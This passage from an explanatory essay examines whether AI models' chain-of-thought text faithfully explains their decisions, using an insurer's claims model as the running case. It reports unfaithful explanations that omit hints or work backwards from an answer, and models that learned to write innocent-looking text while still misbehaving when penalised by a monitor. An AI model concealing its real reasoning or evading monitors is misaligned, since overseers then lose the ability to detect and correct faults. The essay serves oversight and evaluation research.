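$$r=r_{\text{outcome}}+\alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad\text{or}\qquad r=r_{\text{outcome}}+\beta\,\text{CIR}$$

SR is sufficiency, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the extra score counts. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its text, but the gains remained when the researchers removed such repetition before scoring.

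These results are encouraging, but the main ones come from one small model and a set of puzzles. A high causal importance score also doesn't prove that the meaning of the text matters. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models solved more problems after adding meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, apparently because every extra token lets the model do more computation. Cutting off a chain of thought removes that computation as well as the words.

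### When rewarding the answer produces informative text

Rewarding only the answer sometimes works much better than this. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained models to grade solutions. The model writes out its reasoning, marks each step as right or wrong, and then judges whether the whole solution is correct. The reward depends only on that final judgment. After training on 3,200 solutions, a model with 4 billion weights improved from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 at finding the first wrong step, without ever being told which steps were wrong. Uesato and colleagues had seen an early sign of this when their reward models trained on final answers agreed more closely with people's labels for the steps than with the answers themselves.

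Fan and colleagues explain the result with an inequality:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ \ge\ H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side measures how much the written thoughts, $Z$, reveal about which steps are right, $Y$, beyond what the model's internal state, $R$, contained before it wrote anything. $H(D\mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the correct verdict, $D$, given $R$. $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty implied by the model's error rate, $P_e$, and $H(D\mid Y,R)$ is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain if $Y$ were known as well as $R$.

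Suppose the verdict starts out quite uncertain, at 0.9 bits. The trained model is wrong 5% of the time, which corresponds to 0.29 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the steps would leave only 0.1 bits. The thoughts must then contain at least 0.9 − 0.29 − 0.1 = 0.51 bits of information about the steps. But if the model could nearly guess the verdict at a glance, so that the uncertainty started at 0.3 bits, the bound would be negative and wouldn't guarantee that the thoughts contain any information about the steps.

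The guarantee therefore weakens if the model can find a shortcut to the answer, if training fails to make it accurate, or if correct steps don't determine the outcome. Fan and colleagues add that a weak model may need the information but fail to express it as readable steps. Yu and colleagues' results fit the shortcut condition, since the written reasoning was worst on tasks the model could do without it. Fan's method improved average scores by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on tasks where models use tools over many turns, probably with a looser link between steps and success.

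The claims model meets these conditions poorly. It could predict many of the staff's past decisions from the size of the claim or the customer's history. Even perfect reasoning about the policy wouldn't always predict a staff member's decision, because staff make mistakes and use discretion. An insurer that trains the model only on those decisions has little reason to expect the model's text to be informative.

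### Judging the text as an explanation

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a chain of thought to count as a faithful explanation. Applied to the refused claim, they are:

- *Causal relevance.* Each step makes a difference. If someone changed "gradual" to "sudden" in the text and the model still refused, that step would be irrelevant.
- *Causal dependence.* The refusal results from the reasoning, and the reasoning isn't a justification for a decision already made on other grounds.
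- *Completeness.* The text mentions everything important that affected the decision. If the postcode mattered, the text has to include it.
- *Soundness.* The reasoning meets the relevant standards, such as logic or the terms of the policy.

Soundness fits awkwardly with the other three conditions, because an honest account of bad reasoning would fail it. Barez and colleagues concede this and say soundness isn't strictly required, but they later call all four conditions jointly necessary. An insurer looking for faults would learn more from an honest account of a bad reason than from a sound argument the model hadn't used.

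Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is complete by adding a hint, such as "the answer is C", to a question. They then take the cases where the hint changes the model's answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. Barez and colleagues report that in a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and others, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The rate depends on the test. Another study found 59% for DeepSeek-R1, which still means that about two in five explanations left out something that had influenced the answer. Some researchers think such tests exaggerate the problem.

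Many researchers rely on this text anyway. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought, published between April 2024 and June 2025. In 217 of them, the method or the safety argument depended on the text accurately describing the model's computation. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous systems (14 of 37), and similar in law and finance (3 of 13). If the text were unfaithful, the conclusions of these 217 papers would have less support, though they could still be correct.

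There is also evidence in favour of such explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether each person had heart disease or earned more than $50,000 a year. Five other models then tried to predict the first model's answer for a person who differed in one or two facts, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The measure is

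$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions. If explanations raise it from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3, which means that they removed 30% of the mistakes. Scores ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models, over a total of 7,000 pairs of cases.

This is good evidence that the explanations contain real information, and the decisions were similar to an insurer's. But most of the benefit didn't depend on a model explaining itself. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the score for the GPT-5 models fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The results for other families were similar. A sensible argument for an answer apparently helps predict a model's behaviour whoever wrote it, and the model's knowledge of itself adds a little more.

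Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one case, a driverless car could carry straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when race or sex did, so they didn't seem to be mainly attempts to hide prejudice. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure is an average, so it can't guarantee that any particular explanation is safe to rely on.

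An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful to a *monitor*, a person or program that reads the text for signs of trouble. If the claims model writes "this customer is unlikely to appeal", the insurer has something to investigate, even if the rest of the text is unfaithful. The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Monitors work best on long, difficult tasks, where the model needs to write down its intermediate steps to succeed and so can't easily leave them out.

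Developers can ruin this source of evidence by training against it. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Bowen Baker and others in which the reward included a penalty when a monitor flagged the model's text. The models learned to write innocent-looking text while continuing to misbehave. An insurer that finds a bad reason in the text should look for the fault in its data or its reward. Training the model not to write such reasons may hide the fault without fixing it.

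### Reading the model's internal activity

People with access to a model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes between reading the input and writing the output. These sometimes contradict the model's stated reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe research in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked how it had added 36 and 59. The model's explanation was that it had added the digits and carried the one. Its activations showed that it had also used something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which the explanation left out. In another case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The text looked like an ordinary derivation, but the activations showed that the model had started from the 4 and worked backwards.

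Newer tools translate activations into words. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe preliminary work on an improved "lens" that lists the concepts a model is representing at its intermediate layers. If a lens showed "fraud" while the claims model was writing about plumbing, the insurer would have reason to check whether signs of fraud affected the refusal. The lens alone wouldn't establish that, because a model can represent a concept without using it in the decision.

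These tools matter more as models write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Mayne and colleagues tested older models, so their results may be too favourable for current ones.

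Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work. According to Lindsey, it now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months, including tools that catch misbehaviour not visible in a model's text. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. An insurer that rents a model over the internet also can't use them, because it has no access to the model's activations.

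### What the insurer can conclude from a refusal

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) recommends treating a model's stated reasons as arguments for people to evaluate, not as accounts of how it reached its decision. This suits the refused claim well, because a claims handler can check the plumber's report to see whether the leak was gradual and the policy to see whether it excludes gradual leaks. The argument holds only if both are true. If they are, the insurer has a valid ground for refusing however the model arrived at it, just as a proof that passes a proof checker is valid wherever it came from.

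Even a valid argument may be one-sided. The same policy might cover gradual leaks that the customer couldn't have noticed, and the model's text might not mention that. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. They suggest asking different models to argue each side, so the handler could ask another model for the best case for paying the claim before deciding.

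The insurer can't conclude from the stated reason that the model refused because the leak was gradual, that it would have paid for a sudden leak, or that the unmentioned postcode played no part. It can test these conclusions by changing the facts and running the model several times on each version, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If the model refuses in 19 of 20 runs with the real report, and in 18 of 20 with a version saying that the pipe burst that morning, the stated reason evidently made little difference, and the insurer should look for another. To test whether postcodes affect decisions, it would have to change them in many claims.

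The insurer also can't satisfy a law that requires it to explain the principles "actually applied" just by pasting the model's text into a letter. If the decision is fully automatic, the insurer needs evidence from tests like these that the reasons in the letter affected the result. Herrewijnen and colleagues likewise think a model's own explanations are not enough when it makes high-stakes decisions without human involvement.

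Alternatively, a claims handler could decide the claim, treating the model's text as one side's argument, and sign a letter that gives the handler's own reasons. The letter then explains a person's decision, and the customer can question that person about it. This works only if the handler really decides, which the insurer can test on old claims the same way the lender tests its reviewers.
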